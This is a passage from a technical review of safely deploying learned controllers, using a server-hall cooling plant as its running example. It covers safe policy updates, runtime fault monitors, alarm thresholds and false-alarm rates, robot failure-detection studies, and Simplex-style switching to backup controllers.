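Dejavu stayed within its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. The 2015 method was also safe, but its policies barely improved. A method that trained directly in production earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% figure, because even if none had contained a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would have been 14%.

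The guarantee also held only approximately, because it assumes the weights never reach the cap, in which case the average capped weight would be exactly 1. The averages were 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.98 for the grid, so the test left out some of the candidates' costs.

Over whole series of updates, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million production steps for the running robot and 0.8 million for the grid. A robot that acts 50 times a second would take 53 hours to produce 9.6 million steps. At one decision every five minutes, the server hall would take 91 years to produce that many, and more than seven years to produce 0.8 million.

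#### What limits its use

The guarantee concerns expected discounted cost so, like any limit on an average, it permits rare but severe failures.

Dejavu also assumes that the trajectories are independent, start from the same range of conditions and come from a plant that doesn't change. The server hall runs continuously, so each day's starting temperature depends on the day before, and its chillers would get dirty and be cleaned several times during a test lasting years. Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data as the main limitation and leave changing plants and continuous operation to future work.

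The candidate also has to stay close to the baseline, or the weights become too extreme. In the experiments, training therefore penalised policies for moving away from the baseline. A large improvement would need a long series of small updates, each with its own test.

The test assumes that engineers have not used data from the current baseline to train or choose the candidate, but they can easily do so by accident. If they recalibrate a digital twin every week with live measurements and train the candidate in it, they have already used the test data. Calibrating the twin only with data from earlier baselines would avoid this, but the twin would then be out of date.

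### Learning from plant data without a simulator

A policy can also learn from the plant's historical records, without a simulator. Zhan and colleagues did this in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China that hosts a video-sharing website. Their policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the rooms' air-cooling units. They trained it on data recorded every five minutes, covering 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other.

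The main difficulty is that a learning algorithm can overestimate the value of actions the old controllers never tried. Zhan and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for departing from the recorded actions. They also used a network that represents which cooling units and sensors affect one another and a physical principle that links predictions forwards and backwards in time. Before handing control to a policy, they evaluated it on recorded data and inspected its proposed actions.

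Their experiments between January and December 2024 covered more than 2,000 hours. The air-cooling units' energy use, relative to that of the servers, fell by 14% to 21%, and the air entering the servers stayed below the 25 °C threshold. In one longer comparison, the policy ran four units for two weeks, and then the old controllers ran them for two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

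These results come from a working plant, but the percentages apply only to the air-cooling units. In one room the units used about 25 kW, while the servers used 550 kW. The policy typically slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have shifted some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked the water temperature and pump speed before and after two changeovers and found no noticeable difference, but they don't report the chillers' energy use. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing autumn trials with the old controllers' performance in May.

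The safety record is encouraging but limited. Even if the hours were independent, 2,000 hours without a violation would be compatible with about 13 violations a year, by the rule of three. The old controllers were also still running most of the cooling units for part of that time.

#### A hotel controller that learns every night

*From Data to Valves* describes a system whose policy changes far more often. The first version learned in a simulator built from a hotel's records. In those records, valves tended to be open when rooms were hot, because the old controller opened them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this association instead of the valve's cooling effect. In a test of 45 units, it predicted for 26 that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the real data showed energy use rising. The team corrected some of these errors but eventually abandoned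 the simulator.

The second version learns directly from recorded operation, on a small computer in the building. At two in the morning, it makes up to 10,000 training updates using the day's data and older records, which takes about 45 minutes. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one in service. The software then scores the new policy on data from Sundays left out of training, checking how far its actions differ from the old controller's and whether the larger differences make physical sense. If the policy is approved, the software switches to it between two decisions. Engineers can restore the previous version by copying one file back.

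Fixed rules, called the safety envelope, limit every command. Besides the 10-point limit on each change, the software holds a valve position for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than 2%. It can send commands only to units that the operator has registered as live. Training cannot alter these rules. They prevent sudden movements but don't guarantee a safe temperature, because a valve can still close completely in small steps.

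The penalty on change appears to be necessary. When the team replayed sixty days of records in two and a half days, a version without the later corrections drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the old controller. Even with the penalty, small nightly changes could add up, because it keeps each new policy close only to the previous one. The planned four-week test will therefore measure the distance from the original policy, and the median distance must be no more than 5 points.

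The measured results cover speed, memory and prediction. A decision takes less than 0.2 seconds, and a separate forecasting network predicts temperatures five minutes ahead with average errors of 0.11 to 0.39 °C, depending on the type of unit. Neither version of the policy has controlled the hotel, so there are no results for comfort or energy use. The team plans a pilot in which the learned policy and the old controller alternate daily. They calculate that it would take about four weeks to measure a 10% energy saving to within 5 percentage points at 68% confidence, and about four months to measure a 5% saving to within 2.5 points.

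## Detecting faults and unfamiliar conditions during operation

A policy that has passed its trials must still work with worn pumps, drifting sensors and weather that no trial included. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which tracks the system during operation and raises an alarm or triggers a response. A monitor can also detect when the predictions that a safety filter relies on are no longer reliable.

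### What a monitor can watch

The table lists five quantities that a monitor in the server hall could track.

| Quantity | What it catches | What it misses | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a limit | Any fault that warms the measured air | A faulty sensor, or a hot corner without one | Minutes |
| Unfamiliarity of the readings | Conditions missing from the training data | Faults that leave the readings looking normal | Often before the air warms |
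| Disagreement within an ensemble | Situations where the networks had too little data | Errors that all the networks share | Before the action takes effect |
| Gap between predicted and measured response | Dirt, wear, leaks and stuck valves | Faults in equipment that isn't running | Days or weeks for slow faults |
| Progress on the task | Stalls and endless repetition | Failures that happen quickly | Late, because time has to pass first |

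A monitor that tracks how close a value is to its limit should estimate how long it will take to get there. With a limit of 27 °C, air at 26.5 °C that warms by 0.1 °C every five minutes will reach the limit in 25 minutes. If it warms by 0.2 °C every five minutes, it will reach the limit in 12.5 minutes, which is less time than the second chiller needs to start.

Unfamiliar readings are harder to define, because two ordinary readings can form an unusual combination. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. Suppose the water and air temperatures normally rise and fall together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their distances from average in standard deviations. Then

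$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the water and air temperatures are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is 2.5, and about 29% of normal pairs of readings score higher. If the water is 1.5 standard deviations below average and the air 1.5 above, $d^2$ is 22.5, and only about one in 77,000 normal pairs scores higher. Cold water with warm air might mean that a fan has failed. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distance to values inside a robot policy's network, just before it produces an action.

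Disagreement between a robot's successive plans can also signal a fault. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements and replan before finishing it, so the plans overlap. Seligmann and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm if the overlapping parts keep differing. This check can miss a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that holds still when it should be lifting a cup. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore pairs a consistency monitor with a model that uses camera images to check whether the robot is making progress.

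### Detecting slow drift with a cumulative sum

A dirty chiller uses slightly more electricity for the same cooling. The increase may be smaller than the ordinary daily variation, so no single day looks alarming. A cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small errors until they become convincing:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's error, the percentage by which the chiller's electricity use exceeded the model's prediction. The allowance $k$ is the amount of excess that the detector ignores each day, and engineers usually set it to half the smallest change they want to detect. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of low errors does not delay the next alarm.

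Suppose the engineers want to detect a rise of 2 percentage points, so $k$ is 1, and they set the alarm to sound when $S_t$ passes 5. The chiller starts to lose performance on day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error $x_t$ | 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm sounds on day 9, although no daily error was above 4.

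A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 70 days and detects a 2-point rise in about five days on average. A threshold of 10 gives a false alarm about every two and a half years and detects the rise in about ten days. A check on each day's error separately, set to give false alarms as rarely as the threshold of 10, would take about seven weeks to detect the same rise.

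Real errors are not independent, so engineers should choose the threshold from months of recorded data. They also need a second detector for errors in the other direction, because a chiller that seems to use too little electricity may have a faulty meter.

This detector can miss drift if engineers retrain the model often. When they update it every day, as Luo and colleagues did, its predictions gradually shift to match the dirty chiller's performance, so the errors stay small while the chiller gets worse. The detector should therefore compare the plant with a fixed reference model that engineers replace only after an inspection.

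### Checking timed rules

Some faults show up only in the order and timing of events. The air in the server hall may safely pass 26.5 °C for a few minutes, but it should then come down again. Temporal logic is a notation for such requirements:

$$\Box\left(T > 26.5 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,\,15\text{ min}]}\; T \le 26.0\right)$$

The square means "always" and the diamond "at some point in this interval". The rule requires that whenever the air is above 26.5 °C, it returns to 26.0 °C or less within 15 minutes. A program can check it with one stored deadline:

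1. When a reading is above 26.5 °C and no deadline is running, the program sets one for 15 minutes later.
2. If a reading of 26.0 °C or less arrives by the deadline, the program cancels the deadline.
3. If no such reading arrives in time, the program raises an alarm.

Suppose the readings are 26.3 °C at 10:00, then 26.6, 26.7, 26.4 and 26.2 °C at five-minute intervals. The program sets a deadline at 10:05 and raises the alarm at 10:20. An alarm with a plain threshold of 26.5 °C would have switched off again at 10:15. But the program may need the full 15 minutes to determine whether the rule has been broken, so the rule's limits have to leave time for a response.

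*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses rules to monitor a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. One rule raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10° off course and does not return to within 8° in about ten seconds. Another ignores an implausible output unless it lasts two seconds, and a third could allow at most three such outputs in 20 seconds.

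The team chose the rules' limits by running the system many times in a flight simulator. Almost no runs passed with a limit of 30 feet from the centre line, about half passed with a limit of 40 feet, and all passed with a limit of 50 feet. A loose limit makes false alarms rare, but it may let the aircraft leave the runway before the alarm sounds.

A later study by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, used timed rules to choose between two networks. To keep the system from switching back and forth, one rule required a poor image to persist for ten seconds. Both studies used only the simulator, and neither gives detection or false-alarm rates for the rules.

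### Setting an alarm threshold

Most other monitors produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it may go. The usual method is conformal calibration, using scores from periods without faults. Normal scores can also change during a task, for example when a robot grasps an object. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, allow for this in FAIL-Detect, a method for robots that learn by imitating people:

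1. They divide recordings of successful runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, they calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a typical spread $s_t$.
3. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from the average at any moment, in units of $s_t$.
4. They choose $h$ so that 95% of these largest deviations are below it.

The alarm sounds when the score passes $\mu_t + h s_t$. Because the third step covers the whole run, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of causing any false alarm, regardless of its length. This limit holds only if the new run resembles the calibration runs and the second group contains at least 19 runs. In one test on a real robot, Xu and colleagues had only 13 runs in that group. With 13 runs, even a threshold set at the largest deviation can only guarantee a false-alarm chance of at most 1 in 14, or about 7%, for each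 new successful run.

### Base rates and the people who answer alarms

A monitor's false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often it checks. If the server hall's monitor checks every five minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, it produces about 2.9 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once in 100 days, there are about 288 false alarms for every real fault. Even if the monitor catches every fault, only about 0.3% of its alarms are real.

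A false-alarm rate of 1% per check would be acceptable for a monitor that checks once a day, since it would give about one false alarm per real fault. A monitor that checks every five minutes would need a rate of about 1 in 28,800 to achieve this. Conformal calibration would need at least 28,799 independent readings to guarantee that rate, which would take almost eight years to collect at ten per day.

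Adding monitors increases the number of false alarms if any one of them can trigger the alarm. For example, five monitors that run every five minutes and each raise a false alarm in 1% of checks, independently of one another, would together give about 14 false alarms a day. Engineers can instead require two monitors to agree, but the system will then miss faults that only one monitor can detect.

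Requiring three high scores in a row also reduces false alarms, but not by much if high scores tend to follow one another. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million checks. But if each high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%, which is only slightly lower than the 1% chance of a single false alarm. The requirement would also delay every real alarm by ten minutes.

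If an operator spends ten minutes on each alarm, 288 false alarms per real fault take 48 hours of work. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or turn the alarm off, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue. Even if a monitor detects 95% of faults, operators may therefore act on far fewer. Alarms should interrupt an operator only when action is needed soon, and the software should collect weaker signs in a daily report. Each fault should produce one alarm, not one from every sensor it affects. Engineers can trigger occasional test alarms to measure how quickly people respond.

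### Tests on learned robot policies

Much of the recent research on failure detection uses robot arms. Their failures are common enough to count, unlike those of a cooling plant.

FAIL-Detect learns what the robot's observations look like in successful runs, then treats a poor match as a sign of failure. Xu and colleagues tested several ways of scoring the match on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The best scoring methods averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing gives 50%.

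The alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished. An older method, which compares 256 possible plans at each step, was much slower. On one simulated task that took about 151 steps, it raised the alarm at step 352 on average, or step 119 when it used FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold. It took 1.45 seconds to calculate each score, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's best score.

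Three studies give separate figures for detection and false alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) monitors signals inside the policy's network that correspond to recognisable facts, such as "the gripper is about to close". *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares camera images with those from successful demonstrations. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests existing kinds of monitor, including one that measures the time since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre.

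| Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% of successful runs | Median of 10 steps after the failure began |
| Ahmed and colleagues, real arm placing a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | One successful run | Median of 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |
| Rolland and colleagues, real soldering arm | 85.8% of images showing a failure | 25.2% of other images | Not reported |
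| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, simulated arm, first policy | 87.9% | 7.25% of successful runs | Step 133 of 220, on average |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, simulated arm, second policy | 51.9% | 7.04% of successful runs | Step 129 of 220, on average |

The fall from 99% in simulation to 8 out of 11 on the real arm happened partly because the operator stopped failing runs after about two seconds, which left the monitor with little data. The stove result also comes from the best of several versions that Ahmed and colleagues had chosen before fitting any of them. Their main version did not do clearly better than chance on the real arm. In a second task, stacking cups, the best version caught every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first.

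Average detection times can also mislead. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) averages detection time only over the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches only obvious early failures can look faster than one that also catches difficult late ones.

#### Monitors that mostly measure time

In many tests, a successful run stops as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until a time limit. Any monitor whose score rises with time will then seem to detect failures. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *EgoOddball* by replacing existing detectors with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm after a certain number of steps.

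On a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER, a published detector. It matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, the clock scored 90%, a detector based on consistent actions scored 75% to 85%, and a general-purpose vision-language model scored 95%. Twenty runs are too few to establish that the vision-language model is better than the clock.

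Li and colleagues then confirmed the cause in 816 new simulated runs. When all runs were the same length, the clock did no better than guessing. When they changed only the stopping rule, so that successful runs ended early, the clock's balanced accuracy rose to 96.5%.

The detectors may still be useful. On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. Ahmed and colleagues also compared their monitor with a time limit. Their monitor raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, while the time limit took 49 to 158. Xu and colleagues made no such comparison, so run length may account for part of FAIL-Detect's accuracy.

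If all the recorded faults in a server hall happened in summer and most of the normal data come from winter, a monitor could score well by recognising hot weather instead of faults. Engineers should compare fault periods with fault-free periods that had similar weather and load.

### Unusual conditions and unsafe behaviour

Many monitors check for unfamiliar inputs, but an operator wants to know whether something is about to go wrong. Some unfamiliar situations are harmless, and a policy can also fail in situations that look ordinary.

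Rolland and colleagues measured the first problem on the soldering task. Their detector flagged unusual images, whether they showed a failure, such as a dropped soldering iron, or something harmless, such as a few loose screws on the table. When they counted the harmless oddities as normal, the share of normal images that the detector correctly ignored fell by 23 percentage points. Adding a vision-language model to separate harmless oddities from failures recovered part of the loss, but a quarter of the images without a failure still triggered an alarm. At that rate, the server hall would have about 73 false alarms a day.

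Xu and colleagues had similar trouble when they gave the real robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one, or crumpled the towel it had to fold. The policy still succeeded in more than half the runs, but with thresholds set under familiar conditions, most scoring methods raised far too many alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

*SAFE* (2025) argues that general-purpose robots will constantly meet new tasks, so a monitor cannot treat every new task as a failure. It trains a detector on both successful and failed runs. In simulation, the detector gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one an average of 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. For a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, the averages were 80% and 67%.

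Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity is a useful sign of failure. FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 75% without any examples of failures, which matters for a plant where nobody can cause failures on purpose. In the tests of *SAFE*, some unfamiliarity scores slightly outperformed the trained detector on new tasks for two of the four combinations of policy and simulator. Unfamiliar light also led to failures in He, Schumann and Yu's taxiing system, which they found worked well only between about 9 am and 1 pm, because its training images were bright and the aircraft's shadow appeared in view later in the day.

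In their simulations of dirt on the camera lens, a dark spot made no difference in many positions, but it could make the system fail if it was near the horizon or the front wheel. Most alarms would have been false if every spot triggered one, so they used simulation to map the dangerous positions and proposed raising the alarm only for those.

The second problem, failure in familiar conditions, needs a different signal. Seligmann and colleagues tested unfamiliarity and inconsistent plans as signals of failure on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. Their score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For one policy, unfamiliarity scored 0.90 and inconsistency 0.83 on a task with drawers, while on a task with cups they scored 0.78 and 0.97. Using both signals scored 0.91 on drawers and 0.93 on cups, so the combination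 was more dependable, although not always the best for a single task.

Unfamiliar readings justify caution, but they are only weak evidence of danger. In a server hall, the software could respond by widening the safety margin, which wastes some energy if the alarm is false. Stopping a robot in the middle of a task is more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence.

### When acting on an alarm is worthwhile

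Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if each alarm makes it stop, reset and start again. Acting on alarms saves time overall only if the false-alarm rate is below

$$f^{*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{G}{L}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $G$ is the average saving per failed run and $L$ is the loss from one false alarm. In their main test, 13.7% of runs failed. The progress monitor caught most failures, but so late that it saved an average of only 0.08 resets per failure. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to repeat work that would have succeeded. The highest affordable false-alarm rate was therefore about 1%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

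Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could tolerate a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. None of the monitors clearly reduced losses in the two main tests. One did so in half of the tests on weakened policies, which failed more often, so the base rate of failure affected whether monitoring helped.

Some of the monitors also produced more false alarms than intended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set every threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. A monitor that compared several actions sampled from the policy stayed below that, at 2.3%, but the progress monitor reached about 7%. A monitor built like *SAFE* was good at ranking runs by risk, but its threshold did not hold on new tasks, where the false alarm rate reached 26.5%.

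All these failures were simulated timeouts that broke nothing. A cooling failure in the hall can destroy servers, so $G$ is much larger there and more false alarms are acceptable. With 288 false alarms per real fault, acting on alarms is worthwhile if preventing one fault saves more than the cost of 288 unnecessary responses. That may well be true if the response is a little extra cooling, but probably not if it is an engineer's visit at night.

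### When drift should lead to recalibration or retraining

A drift alarm shows that the model's predictions no longer match the plant's measurements, but it does not identify the cause. Engineers should check the sensors first, because retraining on a faulty sensor's data would build its error into the policy. If a second thermometer confirms the readings, they can inspect the equipment. Cleaning a dirty chiller may restore the old behaviour without any change to the software.

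After a permanent change, such as a new row of servers, the engineers need to recalibrate the model and repeat the safety tests on the existing policy. They need to retrain the policy only if it fails those tests or has become too inefficient. A retrained policy is a new candidate and needs its own trials, so retraining after every alarm would mean constant testing in the hall.

The earlier stress tests can help set the trigger. Suppose the policy kept the air below 27 °C in simulation until the chillers had lost 20% of their capacity. An estimated loss of 3% warrants an inspection. At 10%, the engineers could recalibrate the model and repeat the tests. At 15%, they should tighten the working limits or return control to the old rules without waiting for a new policy, because the estimate may be wrong by several percentage points.

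The monitor also needs recalibration after a change. Xu and colleagues found that thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better on the real robot than the original thresholds. But many of those runs were slow or jerky, and the team suggests that some should perhaps have counted as failures. Engineers who recalibrate an alarm on a plant that is already performing badly can also mistake poor performance for normal operation, so they should first check that the new data meet the original standard.

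## Switching to a backup controller

Engineers may have days to respond to a drift alarm about a dirty chiller, but only minutes when the air is warming towards 27 °C. They can't repair equipment or retrain a policy in minutes, so a controller that already works has to take over. Runtime assurance is the general term for using simpler, better understood software to correct or replace an unproven controller while the plant is running. Safety filters correct individual actions, whereas the Simplex architecture hands the whole plant to a backup controller.

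### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three main parts. An advanced controller, such as a learned one, normally runs the plant, and engineers don't need to prove that it is safe. The backup controller is usually less efficient, but engineers have verified it. The decision logic checks the plant at regular intervals and determines which controller's commands reach the equipment. In the server hall, the old rules could serve as the backup, and the decision logic could run on a small separate computer next to the chillers.

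The switch has to happen while the plant is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it within its limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit it yet but can no longer stop in time.

F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, with a human pilot as the advanced controller. The system predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up hard, and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The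 F-16's backup only has to perform one short manoeuvre, while the server hall's backup might have to run the plant for days.

### Why the plant stays within its limits

Let $R$ be the recoverable set, $\beta(s)$ the backup's action in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define $R$ as the largest set that contains no unsafe states and satisfies

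$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R$$

The safety argument then has four steps:

1. The plant starts in $R$.
2. Before passing on the learned controller's action, the decision logic checks whether the plant would still be in $R$ afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead.
3. If not, the backup acts instead, and the definition of $R$ ensures that the plant stays in $R$.
4. The plant is therefore in $R$ at the next check, whichever controller acted, and the same reasoning applies again.

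The argument holds however the learned controller chooses its actions, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the advanced controller, because the proof depends on several premises:

- The plant is in the recoverable set when the learned controller first takes over.
- The backup can keep the plant within its limits from every state in that set, with the equipment available and the disturbances that occur. If a chiller has just stopped and can't restart yet, the set is smaller.
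- The measurements and the model are accurate to within known bounds.
- Each check finishes on time and covers everything that could happen before the next one.
- The decision logic and the backup still work when the learned controller fails.

The argument also covers only the hazards that the chosen limits prevent. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about certifying military aircraft that have a neural-network controller behind a safety filter. In the server hall, a backup that keeps the air below 27 °C does not protect against a water leak.

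### When to switch in the server hall

Suppose the air can warm by up to 0.1 °C a minute after a jump in server load. The backup runs the fans at full speed and lowers the water temperature on the chillers already running, which stops the rise within eight minutes. The sensors are accurate to within 0.3 °C, and the local computer checks the temperature every minute. The decision logic must then switch when the reading reaches

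$$27 - (8 \times 0.1) - 0.3 - (1 \times 0.1) = 25.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The last term allows for warming between checks. If the computer checked only every five minutes, when the learned controller acts, it would have to switch to the backup at 25.4 °C. If only the second chiller could stop the rise, its 15-minute start-up time would lower the switching point to 25.1 °C.

If the backup takes eight minutes to respond, the planned working limit of 25.9 °C is too high, because the learned controller could hold the air at a temperature from which the backup might not keep it below 27 °C. Switching at 25.8 °C would prevent this, but the backup would then keep taking over during normal operation. If the engineers cut the response time to six minutes, the switching point rises to 26.0 °C and the planned limit becomes usable.

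Waiting until the air is warming before switching to the backup can be unsafe. If the air is steady at 26.5 °C and the load jumps just after a check, the air could warm for one minute before the next check and for eight more before the backup stops the rise, reaching 27.4 °C.

### Recoverable sets in many dimensions

A recoverable set is easy to calculate for a simple machine. A rover moving at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so it can recover if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. For a plant with dozens of interacting measurements, the calculation can become intractable. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the available methods may find only a small part of the true set.

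A switching rule does not have to include every state from which the backup could recover to be safe. The 25.8 °C rule leaves out many of these states, such as air at 26.2 °C that is cooling quickly, so the backup takes over more often than necessary.

Engineers can also avoid mapping the set by simulating the backup once at every check. The software starts from the state that the proposed action would produce and runs the backup in a model until the plant reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest. However, the prediction usually gets less accurate the further ahead it goes.

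### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, extend this idea so that engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. In the server hall, each check would work as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The backup proposes a plan that begins with this action, then brings the air to a temperature that the plan's last command can hold indefinitely.
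3. The decision logic simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the software stores it and carries out the first action.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the software carries out the next action in the last plan that passed.

A safe plan is therefore always available, even if both controllers propose dangerous actions. The proof requires that a safe plan exists at the start and that the check never accepts an unsafe one. Engineers then have to verify the checking software and its model of the plant instead of the backup controller.

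Mehmood and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. In one test, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision logic rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other, just above the minimum of 1.7.

They also simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

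Half a foot leaves little room for error in the model, although 1,500 feet is already three times the usual threshold for a near collision. The aircraft checks also assumed no wind or sensor error. Accounting for uncertainty took only about two milliseconds of computation for seven robots with simple dynamics, but Mehmood and colleagues consider such calculations intractable for large nonlinear systems.

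Computing time could be a problem too. The simulation of each aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, one processor handling all 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds ahead for each, but a 90-degree turn at the avoidance system's fastest rate takes 30 seconds. With a processor for each aircraft, the simulation could run almost two minutes ahead.

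### An unverified backup on a model car

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a Simplex design with an unverified backup on a one-tenth-scale racing car with learned steering. Twenty times a second, the software calculated everywhere the car could be during the next second if it held its current command. If that region touched a wall or an obstacle, a conventional controller that steers towards gaps took over.

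The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. Musau and colleagues describe this as a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour, but the car might have avoided a collision in some of the other runs without any protection. Fifty-three of the collisions happened at the highest speed with controllers trained by imitation, and predicting further ahead eliminated these in later tests. The calculation of the car's possible positions was sound, but nothing guaranteed that the backup controller could avoid a crash from the point where it took over.

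The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without obstacles. The track was mostly less than a metre wide, so the decision logic kept predicting contact with the walls. The learned controllers steered only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings, so these runs mainly tested the backup.

### A backup that seldom runs

A backup that passed every test at installation may no longer work when the plant needs it. A valve can seize, a password can expire, or an engineer can rename a sensor without updating the backup's rules. These faults can go unnoticed while the learned controller is running the plant.

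Regular tests reduce this risk. Suppose such a fault occurs once in five years on average and stays hidden until the next test. With yearly tests, the backup would be out of order about 10% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to under 1%. The engineers should let the backup run the plant during each test and measure how long it takes to stop a rise in temperature. If it takes ten minutes instead of eight, they have to lower the switching point from 25.8 to 25.6 °C.

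The commercial chiller trials ran their fallback, the old rules, on alternate days. This incidentally tested the fallback, so a serious fault in it would probably have shown up within a day or two.

Tests on ordinary days can still make the backup look better than it is, because it is most likely to take over in a heatwave or after an equipment failure. Engineers can test the backup under these conditions in a simulator, but they should also run it on the first hot days of summer, while the air temperature is still well below its limit.

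The F-16 system's software checks whether the components it relies on are still sending signals and whether their data are plausible. A failure in a supporting system blocks the automatic manoeuvre, because a navigation fault could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. In the server hall, a failed backup should trigger an alarm and tighter limits on the learned controller, because blocking the switch to the backup leaves the hall without protection.

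### Smooth transfer

Switching controllers can disturb the plant even if both controllers work well. While the learned controller is running, the accumulated error in the backup's PID loop can drift far from the value the plant needs. Suppose the learned controller has a cooling valve 60% open, but the backup's accumulated error corresponds to 30%. If the air is 0.8 °C above target and the proportional gain is 10 percentage points per degree, the current error adds 8 points. The backup would move the valve to 38%, reducing the cooling when the hall needs more.

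The remedy, called bumpless transfer, is to keep adjusting the inactive loop's sum so that the loop's output matches the current command. Here the software would set the sum to 52%, so the backup would start at 60% and open the valve further from there.

Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands as the plant approaches the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid abrupt changes, but it can delay the full response. If a gradual handover in the server hall added two minutes to the backup's eight minutes, the switch would have to begin at 25.6 °C. The backup should first match the current command to avoid an accidental loss of cooling, then increase cooling as quickly as the equipment safely allows.

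### Returning control

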